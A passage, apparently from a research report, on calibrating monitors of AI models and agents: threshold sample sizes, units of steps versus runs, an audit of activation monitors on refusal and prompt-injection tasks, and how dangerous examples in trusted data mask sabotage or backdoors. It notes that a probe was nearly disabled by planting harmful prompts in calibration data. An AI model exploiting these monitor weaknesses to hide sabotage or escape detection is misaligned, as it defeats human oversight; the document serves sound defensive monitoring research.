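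### The smallest set that can support a threshold

Let t be the ideal threshold, the score that exactly a share α of harmless traffic exceeds. The most cautious threshold the data can offer is the highest of the m harmless scores. It is too low only if all m examples score below t. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so if the examples are independent, the chance of failure is (1 − α)ᵐ. Keeping that chance at or below δ requires

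m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

| False-alarm budget | Fewest independent harmless cases | Average true false-positive rate with that many |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 59 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 299 | 0.33% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.033% |

The minimum number of examples is roughly three divided by the budget. As the last column shows, a monitor calibrated on the minimum uses only about a third of its budget on average, so it misses attacks that a lower threshold would catch. A single mislabelled example could also set the threshold.

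Budgets for systems that refuse requests tend to be near the bottom of the table. Cunningham and colleagues write that a refusal rate of 0.38%, together with high computing costs, limited the use of an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers. Certifying the 0.05% rate of their final system would take at least 5,990 cases. That is easy with chat prompts but a lot of work if each case is a long agent run that someone has to review.

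### How more examples reduce the margin

With more than the minimum, the operator can use the r-th highest score instead of the highest. This threshold is too low only if fewer than r of the m examples score above t. The number above t follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of failure is

Σⱼ C(m, j) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to r − 1,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from m. The operator picks the largest r that keeps this sum at or below δ.

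With 1,000 examples and a 1% budget, a threshold at the fifth-highest score has a 2.9% chance of exceeding the budget, and one at the sixth-highest has a 6.6% chance, so the rule picks the fifth. The monitor then flags 0.5% of harmless traffic on average. With 10,000 examples, the rule picks the 84th-highest score, and the monitor flags 0.84% on average. The extra data let the operator use more of the budget under the same limit on the risk of exceeding it.

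Gao uses an equivalent form of the rule. If scores have no ties, the true false-positive rate at the r-th highest score follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, whose mean is r/(m + 1). The 95th percentile of that distribution is an upper bound on the rate, and the threshold is the r-th highest score for the largest r whose bound is within the budget. With m = 100 cases, the second-highest score has a bound of 4.7% and the fifth-highest has a bound of 8.9%, so these scores are the thresholds for budgets of 5% and 10%. If no r qualifies, the rule gives no threshold. The bound still holds when scores are tied, as long as the monitor flags only scores strictly above the threshold.

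Many studies use a weaker guarantee, which keeps the false-positive rate within the budget on average over possible calibration sets. This requires only 1/α − 1 cases, or 19 for a 5% budget. Setting the threshold at the highest of 19 scores gives an average false-positive rate of 5%, but there is a 38% chance that the true rate for a given calibration set exceeds 5% and a 14% chance that it exceeds 10%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns of this problem with small sets.

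*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 calibration points, which typically keep the actual error rate between 8% and 12% when the nominal rate is 10%. This advice works poorly for lower nominal rates. With 1,000 points and a nominal rate of 1%, the variance formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the actual error rate a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, nearly a third of the nominal rate.

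In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared the two guarantees on monitors that score a language model's output as it appears. On mathematical reasoning, the average guarantee caught more wrong answers because its threshold was less conservative. They suggest using the stronger guarantee when a single violation would have serious consequences and there are enough data. It also seems the better choice for an operator who calibrates only once and must keep the resulting threshold.

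### Steps, runs and tasks

All of this assumes that the cases are independent. Steps in the same agent run share a task, a system prompt and a history, so a thousand steps from 20 runs are not a thousand independent cases. The operator has to decide what a single case is before counting how many there are.

The choice between steps and runs should depend on what an alarm does. If it blocks a single tool call, the budget can apply to steps. If it stops a run or sends the whole run to a reviewer, the budget should apply to runs, because false alarms accumulate across steps. With a 5% rate per step, 40% of harmless ten-step runs would raise at least one alarm if the steps were independent. Real steps are seldom independent, and Gao points out that the rate per step is then a poor guide to the rate per run. For ten steps at 5%, the rate per run could range from 5%, if every step in an affected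 run raises an alarm, to 50%, if no run has more than one.

Working backwards from a budget per run gives tiny numbers. To keep false alarms to 1% of 50-step runs, independent steps would each need a rate of

1 − 0.99^(1/50) ≈ 0.0201%.

Certifying that rate with 95% confidence would take about 14,900 steps, each from a different run.

The operator can use far fewer examples by applying the rule to whole runs, with each run's highest step score as its score. This works because a run raises an alarm exactly when its highest step score exceeds the threshold. A 1% budget then takes 299 harmless runs. The steps within a run can depend on one another in any way, since each run contributes only one number. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used successful agent runs to set thresholds for a monitor that reads records of each step. With a 10% budget, which the method guarantees only on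 average, the monitor caught between 56% and 93% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark.

Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, compared calibrating on each run's highest score with dividing the false-alarm budget equally among the steps. They monitored an 18-step image generator for runs that would reproduce a training image. With a 5% budget, calibrating on the highest score led to false alarms on 4.4% to 5.0% of harmless runs. Dividing the budget led to only 1.7% to 2.1%, because scores at nearby steps rise and fall together. Both methods caught over 99% of the reproductions, but calibrating on the highest score raised alarms earlier. Under the average guarantee, it also needed at least 19 calibration runs instead of 359.

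Sometimes an alarm changes the scores that come after it. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, studied a monitor that checks sensor-based predictions for an AI agent that schedules machine maintenance. When the monitor rejects a reading, it leaves that reading out of the machine's history, so it judges the next readings against older data and may reject them too. A threshold set on separate readings to reject 5% of harmless ones actually rejected 14%. When the researchers instead set the threshold by replaying whole machine histories with the alarm rule on, the monitor rejected 2.7%. An operator whose monitor pauses an agent or changes what it sees next should also calibrate on whole histories replayed with the alarm rule on.

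Calibration runs, like calibration prompts, need to be as long as real ones. Besides the probe that flagged 82% of very long harmless prompts, Kramár and colleagues tested two others that take a maximum over tokens. One probe's false-alarm rate rose from 1.0% on short, ordinary prompts to 13.6% on very long ones, and the other's rose from 1.9% to 44%.

Even whole runs may not be independent. Ten runs of one task resemble each other more than runs of ten different tasks, and Lee, Barber and Willett note in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) that the standard assumptions may fail for grouped or repeated measurements. The loss of information can be roughly estimated with a formula from survey statistics. If each task contributes n runs and false alarms within a task have correlation ρ, then m runs carry about as much information as m / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones.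 With a correlation of 0.5, 300 runs split evenly across 30 tasks are equivalent to about 55 independent runs, too few for even a 5% budget. It is usually better to collect one run from each of many tasks than many runs from a few.

### Four monitors put to the test

Gao's October 2026 audit applies the 95% rule to activation monitors in four settings. One monitor flags high-stakes requests, the task studied in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Another predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request.

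The other two monitors read the activations of Qwen2.5-7B as it works as an agent. On AgentDojo, the monitor predicts whether the agent will obey a planted instruction. One case is ten attempts at the same task with the same planted instruction. The case counts as a false alarm if the monitor's score exceeds the threshold on any attempt where the agent behaved safely, and as a detection if the score exceeds it on any attempt where the agent obeyed. The last setting comes from *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), a collection of 375 web tasks. The agent uses SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records, and the monitor predicts before each action whether the task will fail. One case is a task template, which may cover several runs.

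| Setting | Independent harmless cases for calibration | AUROC | 5% budget: detected / false alarms | 10% budget: detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.945 | 50.0% / 1.0% | 64.6% / 2.0% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 71.9% / 1.8% | 77.8% / 8.7% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.803 | 5.3% / 0% | 52.6% / 18.7% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

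Before looking at these detection rates, Gao decided that a useful monitor should catch at least 80% at both budgets, but none did. The 80% threshold is a project rule with no special authority. Gao distinguishes three reasons for falling short, which are more informative than the threshold itself: too little data, poor separation and poor transfer.

ST-WebAgentBench had too few independent harmless cases for a 10% false-positive budget. That budget needs 29 cases, and there were only 23, enough for a budget of 12.2% at the lowest. The shortage is easy to overlook because there was plenty of raw data. The test part alone had 2,237 scored steps from 173 runs, but these came from only 28 harmless task templates. The monitor got no threshold, so it never raised an alarm. Someone who saw only its false-positive rate of zero might have thought it was excellent.

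The refusal monitor had plenty of data, but its scores did not separate the two classes well enough. When Gao set thresholds without the safety margin, detection at the 5% budget rose only from 71.9% to 74.8%, so the margin explains little of the shortfall there. At the 10% budget, detection rose to 81.3%, but the monitor then flagged 11.4% of harmless requests. More calibration data can shrink the margin but does not change the scores.

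Changing the scores requires changing the monitor. In an exploratory test, Gao retrained a monitor to focus on the part of the ranking where false alarms are rare. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget it caught 81.1% of refusals with fewer false alarms. A version aimed at the 5% budget did much worse than the original.

Both problems may affect the high-stakes monitor. With 69 cases, its 5% threshold had to be set at the highest score of any harmless case, and it flagged only 1.0% of harmless requests in the test. A larger set would probably have allowed a lower threshold, so the monitor would have caught more high-stakes requests, but these data don't show how many more.

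The AgentDojo monitor transferred poorly. Its 10% threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 harmless calibration scores, so about 4 of the 75 harmless test cases should have exceeded it, but 14 did. If calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more would be 0.17%. That calculation assumes independent cases, but *AgentDojo* (2024) builds its cases by combining user tasks with planted tasks. Gao kept the user tasks in the calibration and test sets separate, but cases within each set can share one. The 100 calibration cases may therefore amount to fewer than 100 independent ones, which would make the 14 less surprising.

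AgentDojo also had a separation problem, and the monitor that ranked cases better caught fewer of them. The monitor in the table reads the last token of the request to the model and caught 2 of 38 dangerous cases at the 5% budget. A secondary monitor, which averages activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts but caught none. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this, because missing all 38 rules out a true detection rate above 7.6% with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as for harmless cases. The secondary monitor raised no false alarms even at the 10% budget, so its thresholds may have been too high for the test cases. If so, poor transfer also contributed.

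The choice of unit made a large difference. Gao recalculated the results with one attempt per case instead of ten, for a comparison monitor that uses the text and other visible information but no activations. At the 5% budget, this monitor caught 5 of 14 dangerous cases with one attempt and 2 of 38 with ten. Only four of the ten possible single-attempt versions had enough harmless cases to set a 5% threshold. Results for an agent that tries ten times therefore cannot be carried over to one that tries once.

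These results do not show that activation monitors fail in general. Adding activations to the comparison monitor raised detection at the 5% budget from 38% to 64% for high-stakes requests and from 61% to 72% for refusals, but brought no such gain on AgentDojo. Both agent tests used one layer of a single 7-billion-parameter model. The AgentDojo test covered one kind of attack and four groups of tasks with few cases in each, and it had 38 dangerous cases, below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set. The other agent test covered one application. The four monitors predict different things, and only the AgentDojo one concerns an agent carrying out an attack, so averaging their results would be meaningless.

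### Guarantees for a single type of task

A certified threshold limits false alarms over all harmless traffic taken together, so the monitor can still flag one type of task far more often than the rest, as happened with the Slack tasks in AgentDojo. Better statistics cannot remove this problem entirely. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that no method can guarantee an exact error rate for every individual case without assumptions about the data.

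An operator can get guarantees for groups chosen in advance, but each group needs its own examples. In 299 runs drawn from ordinary traffic, a type of task that makes up 2% of runs will appear about six times. If none of the six raises an alarm, the operator can rule out only false-alarm rates above 39% for that type. Certifying a 1% limit separately for ten types takes 2,990 runs. If the operator wants 95% confidence that all ten limits hold at once, a simple method is to allow each limit a 0.5% chance of being wrong, which raises the total to 5,280 runs.

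A looser limit is more realistic for rare types of work. For example, an operator who can tolerate false alarms on 10% of authorised deletions can collect 29 independent runs that each contain an authorised deletion and check that none exceeds the general threshold. If the plan allows for one false alarm, the operator needs 46 runs.

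## What happens if the set already contains the dangerous behaviour?

Reviewers miss dangerous examples and monitoring has gaps, so an operator should expect some in the trusted set, either from the first collection or from recent traffic added later to refresh it. These examples raise the alarm threshold if they are in the calibration data, and they make the dangerous behaviour look normal if they are in an anomaly detector's reference data. If they are in a probe's training data, labelled "harmless", they distort the boundary between the classes. Operators often split one collection into reference and calibration data, so a monitor can suffer from more than one of these effects at once.

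### How contamination raises the threshold

Suppose a monitor scores every dangerous case above every harmless one. A share ε of the calibration set is dangerous, and the operator sets the threshold so that a share α of the set scores above it. If ε is larger than α, every example above the threshold is dangerous, but only α/ε of the dangerous examples are above it. New dangerous cases with the same distribution of scores will exceed the threshold at the same rate.

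If ε is smaller than α, every dangerous example lies above the threshold, together with a few harmless ones. The monitor still catches everything, and its false-positive rate falls to (α − ε)/(1 − ε), or roughly α − ε. With a 1% budget, the results are:

| Dangerous share of the calibration set | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 100% | 0% |
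| 2% | 50% | 0% |
| 5% | 20% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% |

Contamination therefore doesn't reduce detection until it reaches the budget, but beyond that point it reduces detection sharply. Strict budgets tolerate less contamination. A system that may flag only 0.05% of exchanges detects half as many dangerous ones if one calibration example in 1,000 is dangerous.

Real monitors rank imperfectly, which makes things worse. For any monitor, the flagged harmless and dangerous examples must add up to the flagged share of the calibration set:

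(1 − ε) · FPR + ε · TPR = α.

Since the FPR cannot be negative, the detection rate cannot exceed α/ε. A better probe or a more sensitive layer cannot raise this limit, as long as the dangerous examples in the set are typical of those in the traffic.

The safety margins that small sets require lower the ceiling on detection further. With 1,000 examples and a 1% budget, the 95% rule puts the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth. If the top k scores all belong to dangerous examples and the threshold is the r-th highest, a new dangerous case exceeds it with probability r/(k + 1). Ten dangerous examples in the 1,000 would cut detection to 5/11, or 45%, even though contamination is only 1%, the same as the budget. With the minimum of 299 examples, the threshold is the highest score, so a single dangerous example would halve detection on average.

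Unusual examples can do more damage than that. If the contaminating examples are the most extreme that exist, the threshold ends up above nearly every other dangerous case. That would explain how Shire and Kim almost disabled a probe by replacing 1% of a calibration set with well-chosen harmful prompts.

### Why the false-alarm rate looks fine

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, proved a general version of this result. (The "reference data" of their title are calibration data in the terms used here.) Let the set contain n₀ harmless and n₁ dangerous examples, and let s be the average share of those dangerous examples that score above the threshold. Then the probability of flagging a new harmless case is at most

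α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) · (s − α).

The rate stays within the budget whenever the dangerous examples in the set exceed the threshold at least as often as the budget allows for harmless ones (s ≥ α). Any monitor that works better than chance at that threshold meets this condition. The theorem bounds the average rate over calibration sets, the weaker of the two guarantees an operator can ask for.

The condition can fail if the dangerous examples tend to score lower than harmless ones, but this can raise the false-alarm rate only slightly. In the worst case s is 0, and with 5% contamination and a 1% budget, the bound on the false-alarm rate rises to 1.05%.

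*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by pairing each score in the contaminated set with a score from a hypothetical clean set. If the unusual events tend to score higher, the scores can be paired so that every contaminated score is at least as high as its partner, so contamination can raise the threshold but not lower it. The paper describes this as failing safe, which is fair for physicists, who mainly want to avoid announcing a particle that does not exist. For a monitor of dangerous behaviour, a higher threshold is unsafe because it can cause the monitor to miss the behaviour it is meant to detect.

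Bashari and colleagues tested the result on three tabular datasets (such as credit-card transactions) and six image datasets. In one image test, the normal examples were pictures of everyday objects and the outliers were photographs of house numbers. With 5% contamination and a 1% budget, the detector flagged 0.2% of normal images and 14% of outliers, which is consistent with the 20% ceiling for this test. Removing every outlier from the calibration set raised detection to about 30%. Contamination may have reduced detection by more than this comparison shows, because the detector was fitted to equally contaminated data in both cases.

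A check of false alarms will not reveal any of this. If the operator tests the monitor on a held-out part of the same collection, it will flag about a share α of it, as planned. On separately verified harmless data, the rate will be below the budget, which looks like good performance. A suspiciously low rate could be a warning, but an ordinary safety margin produces one too. The operator can measure the loss directly only by testing the monitor on dangerous cases, and then only for the kinds of danger those cases represent.

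### Masking: when the behaviour becomes part of normal

Contaminated reference data do a different kind of harm, because they change the scores themselves. Suppose harmless activations have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 along some direction, and the dangerous behaviour moves them by d. If a share ε of the reference data shows the behaviour, the estimated mean moves to εd and the estimated variance grows to 1 + ε(1 − ε)d². The distance of the behaviour from "normal" is then

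(1 − ε)d / √(1 + ε(1 − ε)d²).

Dangerous examples in the calibration set reduce the measured distance between dangerous behaviour and the set. If that distance is d = 10 with a clean set, it falls to 7.0 with 1% contamination and 4.0 with 5%. Statisticians call this masking, because the outliers distort the estimates used to detect them. Masking also limits the measured distance for more extreme behaviour. As d grows, the measured distance approaches √((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the contaminated fraction of the set. This limit is 9.9 at 1% contamination and 4.4 at 5%.

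Masking does harm because it shrinks the distance along this direction to 4 but does not shrink the scores along the other directions. If the monitor used only this direction and had clean calibration data, masking would hardly matter, because the same inflated standard deviation would shrink the harmless scores too.

In a Mahalanobis detector with 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance of harmless cases has a standard deviation of about 90. If the dangerous behaviour is displaced by d = 30 along one dimension, it adds 900 to the squared distance when the reference set is clean, and a detector with a 1% budget catches essentially every case. With 1% contamination, the behaviour adds only 89, about one standard deviation, and the detector catches about 9% of cases. With 5% contamination, it adds 18 and the detector catches about 2%. These figures assume normally distributed activations, a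 clean calibration set and estimates that are perfect apart from the contamination, so the loss is entirely due to masking.

Other anomaly scores fail at different levels of contamination. A nearest-neighbour score based on the distance to the fiftieth closest reference example still works when the set contains 49 examples of the dangerous behaviour, because the fiftieth neighbour of a new dangerous case will be a distant harmless example. With more than 50, that neighbour is probably a nearby dangerous example, so the score drops sharply. In a reference set of 10,000, this happens at about 0.5% contamination.

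*TACTIC for Navigating the Unknown* (2026) compared many detectors on tabular data after adding unlabelled anomalies to the reference set at each dataset's natural rate. Most detectors performed noticeably worse, particularly those that estimate how densely normal examples fill the space. The paper's own detector, whose training had included contaminated sets, was the most robust.

### Robust estimates and their limits

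A robust estimate is one that a minority of bad examples cannot move far. In one dimension, the median can replace the mean, and the median distance from the median, suitably scaled, can replace the standard deviation. With d = 10 and 5% contamination, these estimates put the behaviour at a distance of 9.3 instead of 4.0.

The minimum covariance determinant is a standard method for data with many dimensions. It searches for the subset of examples, often about half, that fills the smallest volume, and computes the mean and covariance from that subset alone. If the dangerous examples lie far from the rest, including them would enlarge the volume, so the search leaves them out.

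This becomes difficult with activations. With 4,096 dimensions, a method that keeps half the data needs more than 8,192 examples before the covariance matrix can be inverted, and many more for a stable estimate. Distant examples are also hard to recognise. A displacement of 10 along one direction adds 100 to a squared distance that already varies by about 90, so many harmless examples are just as far away.

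*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tests several cleaning methods, including spectral filtering, which looks for suspicious directions instead of distant examples. A group of outliers that all lie in the same direction increases the variance along it, so the method finds the direction of greatest variance and scores each example by how far it lies along that direction. At 1% contamination, a displacement of 30 raises the variance from 1 to 9.9, which is easy to see. A displacement of 10 raises it to only 2.0, which is harder to see because, with 10,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, chance alone would produce a direction with a measured variance of about 2.7, even if the true variance were 1 in every direction.

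Real activations don't have equal variances, either. The direction of greatest variance may well separate code from prose, or English from Portuguese.

Robust estimators can treat any small, distinctive group as contamination, even a harmless one. For example, authorised deletions might make up 2% of an agent's harmless work and form such a group. The estimator could discard them along with the sabotage, and the monitor would then flag authorised deletions, which is the error that hard negatives were collected to prevent. Fitting a separate robust estimate for each kind of work would help, if each kind has enough examples.

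### Mislabelled examples in a probe's training data

A probe has some protection against mislabelled examples because it also learns from correctly labelled dangerous ones. Suppose its training data contain 1,000 correctly labelled dangerous examples and 10,000 examples labelled harmless, 1% of which are actually dangerous. If the probe cannot distinguish the 100 mislabelled examples from the other 1,000 dangerous ones, a well-fitted probe will give such cases a 91% probability of danger (1,000/1,100). Harmless cases will still score far lower, so dangerous cases will still rank above them.

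With only 50 labelled dangerous examples, the wrong labels outnumber the right ones and the probability drops to 33%. A probe that raised an alarm at 50% would miss these cases. A probe whose threshold was set on clean calibration data could still catch them, because ordinary harmless cases get much lower probabilities than 33%.

Logistic regression is still sensitive to extreme mistakes. Its penalty for a dangerous-looking example labelled harmless grows roughly in proportion to the score, so an example with a score of 10 receives about 14 times the penalty of one on the boundary. Training can reduce that penalty by shrinking all the weights or by relying less on the features that gave the example its high score.

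Random labelling mistakes seem fairly harmless in practice. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) flipped 5%, 10% and 15% of the training labels of linear probes on Pythia, a family of open language models. This slightly lowered the correlation between the probes and automatically discovered features, which is an indirect measure of how well the probes classify.

Mistakes in a trusted set are unlikely to be random, though. An earlier monitor or a tired reviewer will tend to miss the same kind of case repeatedly. If every example of quiet sabotage in the training data is labelled "harmless", there are no correct labels to offset the error, and the probe learns to treat whatever distinguishes quiet sabotage from crude sabotage as a sign of safety.

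### Tests on language-model activations

Research on activations usually starts from a clean reference set, as Mallen and colleagues did. In *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023), Rateike, Cintas and colleagues looked for false statements in the activations of two language models, using activations from true statements as the reference. They left contaminated reference sets for future work.

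Naagarajan and Streif (2026) ran the most direct test, in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, and found that contamination had surprisingly little effect on their activation-based anomaly detector. They monitored an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B that served simulated airline and shop customers. The detector measured how many standard deviations the activation at each step lay from the average of trusted, successful runs, and scored each run by its most unusual step. They then added unlabelled failed runs to the 21 trusted ones. At 30% contamination, the detector's AUROC was 0.849, against 0.842 with a clean set. The AUROC of a comparison detector that measured the text of the run fell from 0.857 to 0.753.

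Naagarajan and Streif attribute the difference to what each detector averages. Most steps in a failed run are normal, so a failed run hardly changes an average taken over steps. If one step in ten of a failed run were unusual, for example, 30% contamination of runs would mean only 3% contamination of steps. The text detector represents each run as a single point, so 30% of the points in its average would come from failed runs.

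Runs containing sabotage would also consist mostly of routine steps, so some of this protection may carry over. It would be weaker if the operator fills the reference data with turns where the agent had a reason and an opportunity to misbehave, since undetected misbehaviour is most likely there.

The failures in this test were unfinished or botched tasks, not dangerous behaviour. In 82 of the 144 failed runs the agent attempted a wrong change to the records, and in the other 62 it gave up. The set of 21 runs is also too small to certify even a 10% budget. Most importantly, the test measured only the AUROC, so it cannot show the damage that contaminated calibration data would do. With clean data and a 10% budget, this detector caught 56% of failed runs. If the threshold came from a set in which 30% of the runs were similar failures, the α/ε ceiling would limit detection to 33%, even if the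 AUROC stayed the same.

Keenan and colleagues also contaminated the trusted set of their functional-attribution method, which compares inputs by how small changes to the model's weights affect its response to them. They did this with a backdoored image classifier. When 5% of the trusted images contained the backdoor trigger, the standard version's AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931. A version that compares each image with the trusted images of one class at a time fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878. This may be because the backdoor sends every triggered image to the same class, so these images can be a large share of that class's trusted images.

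Contamination could also be concentrated when an operator keeps separate references or thresholds for different contexts. If all the dangerous runs belong to one of ten equally large contexts, 1% contamination overall becomes 10% in that context.

Detection hardly changed when the trusted images contained a different backdoor's trigger. That makes sense for a reference set, because examples of one unusual mechanism do not explain another. But when calibration data is used to set a threshold, high-scoring jailbreaks in it would raise the threshold for sabotage as well.

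Some methods tolerate far less contamination. Zeng and colleagues examined defences that rely on a small set of images believed to be clean to protect against poisoned training images. One detector caught 99.95% of poisoned images when all 100 images in that set were clean, but only 3.11% when one of them was poisoned. This result and the agent test differ too much to support a general rule about how much contamination is tolerable. But an operator can measure the tolerance of a particular monitor by adding known dangerous examples to a copy of the reference set and refitting the monitor.

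### Deleting the suspicious examples

An obvious way to clean the calibration data is to delete the examples with the highest scores. Bashari and colleagues tried this under the most favourable assumption, that the operator knows exactly how many outliers there are. They compared it with a method in which a person labels only the 50 highest-scoring examples and removes just the outliers among them. The table gives averages over the six image datasets, with a 1% budget and 3,000 calibration examples. The three figures in each cell are for contamination of 1%, 3% and 5%, and detection is relative to no cleaning.

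| Cleaning method | False-positive rate | Relative detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% / 0.5% / 0.4% | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Delete the highest scores | 1.7% / 2.7% / 3.6% | 1.66 / 2.79 / 4.16 |
| Label the top 50, remove outliers | 1.0% / 1.0% / 0.8% | 1.17 / 1.52 / 1.79 |
| Remove every outlier (ideal) | 1.0% / 1.0% / 0.9% | 1.17 / 1.55 / 1.96 |

Deletion gives the highest detection rate, but only because it exceeds the false-alarm budget. Deleting the top scores also removes some harmless examples, the ones that show how high harmless scores can go. If a monitor could not separate the classes at all, deleting the top 5% and then setting a 1% threshold on the rest would flag about 6% of harmless cases. The experiment's false-alarm rate of 3.6% lies between that and the 1% that a perfect monitor would give.

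Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, explains when deletion does work. Suppose a rule keeps a share p_h of the harmless examples and a share p_d of the dangerous ones. Contamination among the examples that remain is then

ε′ = ε·p_d / ((1 − ε)·p_h + ε·p_d).

If 5% of the set is dangerous and the rule keeps 98% of harmless examples but only 20% of dangerous ones, contamination falls to 1.1%. If the rule keeps the same percentage of both, contamination stays at 5%, no matter how many examples the operator deletes.

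A good deletion rule also has to preserve the distribution of scores among the harmless examples. Wang shows that the distortion depends on how strongly a harmless example's chance of being kept is related to its score. Deleting by the monitor's own score makes that relation as strong as possible. Deleting on other evidence would be better, such as a log entry of the agent opening files unrelated to its task. Even this could distort the threshold if harmless runs with such entries also tend to score high.

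### Labelling them instead

Labelling avoids the distortion because harmless examples with high scores stay in the set. At 1% contamination, the 3,000 calibration images included 30 outliers, few enough for 50 labels to cover, and detection matched the ideal. At 5% there were 150 outliers, so 50 labels left most of them in the set.

Labelling a small number of the highest-scoring examples still raises detection considerably. If 150 of 3,000 examples are dangerous and the monitor scores all of them above the rest, a 1% threshold sits at the thirtieth-highest score and catches 20% of dangerous cases. Labelling and removing the top 50 lowers the threshold to about the eightieth-highest original score and raises detection to 53%. Labelling and removing another 70 would bring detection close to 100%.

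The same 50 labels help much less if the operator uses them to build a small clean set. In the image tests, a detector calibrated on such a set detected nothing with a 1% budget, because 50 examples are too few to set a threshold that strict.

Bashari and colleagues proved that labelling keeps false alarms approximately within the budget with at most α(n + 1) labels for a calibration set of n examples. That limit is only 30 labels here, but the false-alarm rate stayed within budget with 50. These results, too, come only from tabular and image data.

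A reviewer who labels only the highest-scoring examples will miss dangerous behaviour that the monitor scores low. The missed examples do little harm in the calibration data, since they barely affect the threshold, but in the reference data they may be the reason the behaviour scores low.

In the earlier example, the detector has 4,096 dimensions and the behaviour is displaced by 30. Suppose the calibration set has 3,000 examples and 5% of them are dangerous. With a clean reference, the 50 highest-scoring examples would all be dangerous. If the reference is also 5% contaminated, only about four of the top 50 would be. The reviewer would remove those four and could easily conclude that the set was nearly clean.

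The reference data therefore need a check that does not depend on the monitor's score. One option is to review a random sample. If reviewers find nothing dangerous in 299 examples, the operator can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the set is dangerous, provided the reviewers can recognise the behaviour.

People who check a calibration set by hand may miss dangerous examples in it. In Zeng and colleagues' study, people were good at spotting poisoned images with wrong labels, though they still missed many. When the attack made small changes to an image and left its label correct, the sets people selected were hardly cleaner than random ones. An agent's sabotage might similarly be one plausible line in a long code change.

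Automated methods can help when they use a different kind of evidence. Zeng and colleagues looked for the split of a contaminated dataset that makes a model trained on one part perform worst on the other, because they expected poisoned examples to follow different patterns from clean ones. Their method selected subsets with no poisoned images under a wide range of attacks. It could also reject many clean images, because the defences needed only a small set. An activation monitor can't discard clean examples as freely, since its set must be broad as well as clean.

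Other methods keep the suspicious examples and learn from them. *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2022) alternates between guessing which training examples are anomalous and updating the detector on those guesses, with one objective for normal examples and another for anomalies. This improved results on image, tabular and video data. *HaloScope* (2024) applies a similar idea to language models, treating ordinary, unlabelled outputs as a mixture of true and false statements, estimating which are which, and training a classifier on the estimates. Both approaches need initial guesses that are better than chance, so neither is likely to detect a behaviour that looks normal to the detector from the start.

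An operator can also use a small verified set to test statistically whether a larger collection is contaminated. In simulations for *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025), the best tests used 20 clean examples and detected contamination almost every time in batches of 100 that were 30% contaminated. If the contamination rate were 1%, more than a third of such batches would contain no contaminated examples. These tests are therefore better suited to rejecting a contaminated data source than to certifying that a source is clean.

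### When the behaviour is everywhere

All of these remedies rely on most of the set being clean. Sycophancy may break that assumption, as would a hidden motivation like the one Anthropic trained into Claude Haiku 3.5.

If 90% of the reference answers are flattering and d is 10, the masking formula puts flattering answers 0.3 standard deviations from the mean and honest ones 2.8, so an anomaly detector flags the honest answers. In the threshold result, the ceiling on detection falls to α as ε approaches 1, so the monitor flags the behaviour no more often than the budget allows for harmless cases. A robust estimator makes matters worse, because it treats the honest minority as the contamination.

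For a probe, the equivalent is a training set in which the behaviour is equally common under both labels. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) created this situation by shuffling the training labels that marked medical answers as correct or incorrect. The probes' AUROC fell from between 0.71 and 0.77 to an average of 0.49, which is about chance.

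Sorting such a set cannot supply the missing contrast between examples with and without the behaviour. That contrast has to come from another source, for example answers that people have written or corrected. Even a few hundred of those would help a monitor detect the behaviour more than another million of the model's own conversations would.

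## What goes wrong when deployment traffic differs from the set?

Even a perfectly clean trusted set represents only the traffic sampled for it. After deployment, customers bring new kinds of work, and developers add tools or update the model. These changes shift the monitor's scores while its threshold stays fixed.

Suppose harmless calibration scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and dangerous cases have mean 3 and the same spread. Allowing a 1% false-positive rate puts the threshold at 2.33, which catches 75% of dangerous cases. The table shows the effect of several later changes.

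| Change after calibration | Harmless cases flagged | Dangerous cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% |
| Harmless scores rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 75% |
| Harmless scores rise by 1 | 9.2% | 75% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.04% | 37% |
| Only dangerous scores fall by 1 | 1% | 37% |

If scores on harmless traffic rise, an operator will soon notice, because reviewers get several times as many alarms. A fall in all scores is easier to misread. The alarms almost stop, which looks like an improvement, but the monitor now misses 63% of dangerous cases instead of 25%. The averaging probe in the Gemini study likewise raised few alarms and missed dangerous cases on very long prompts.

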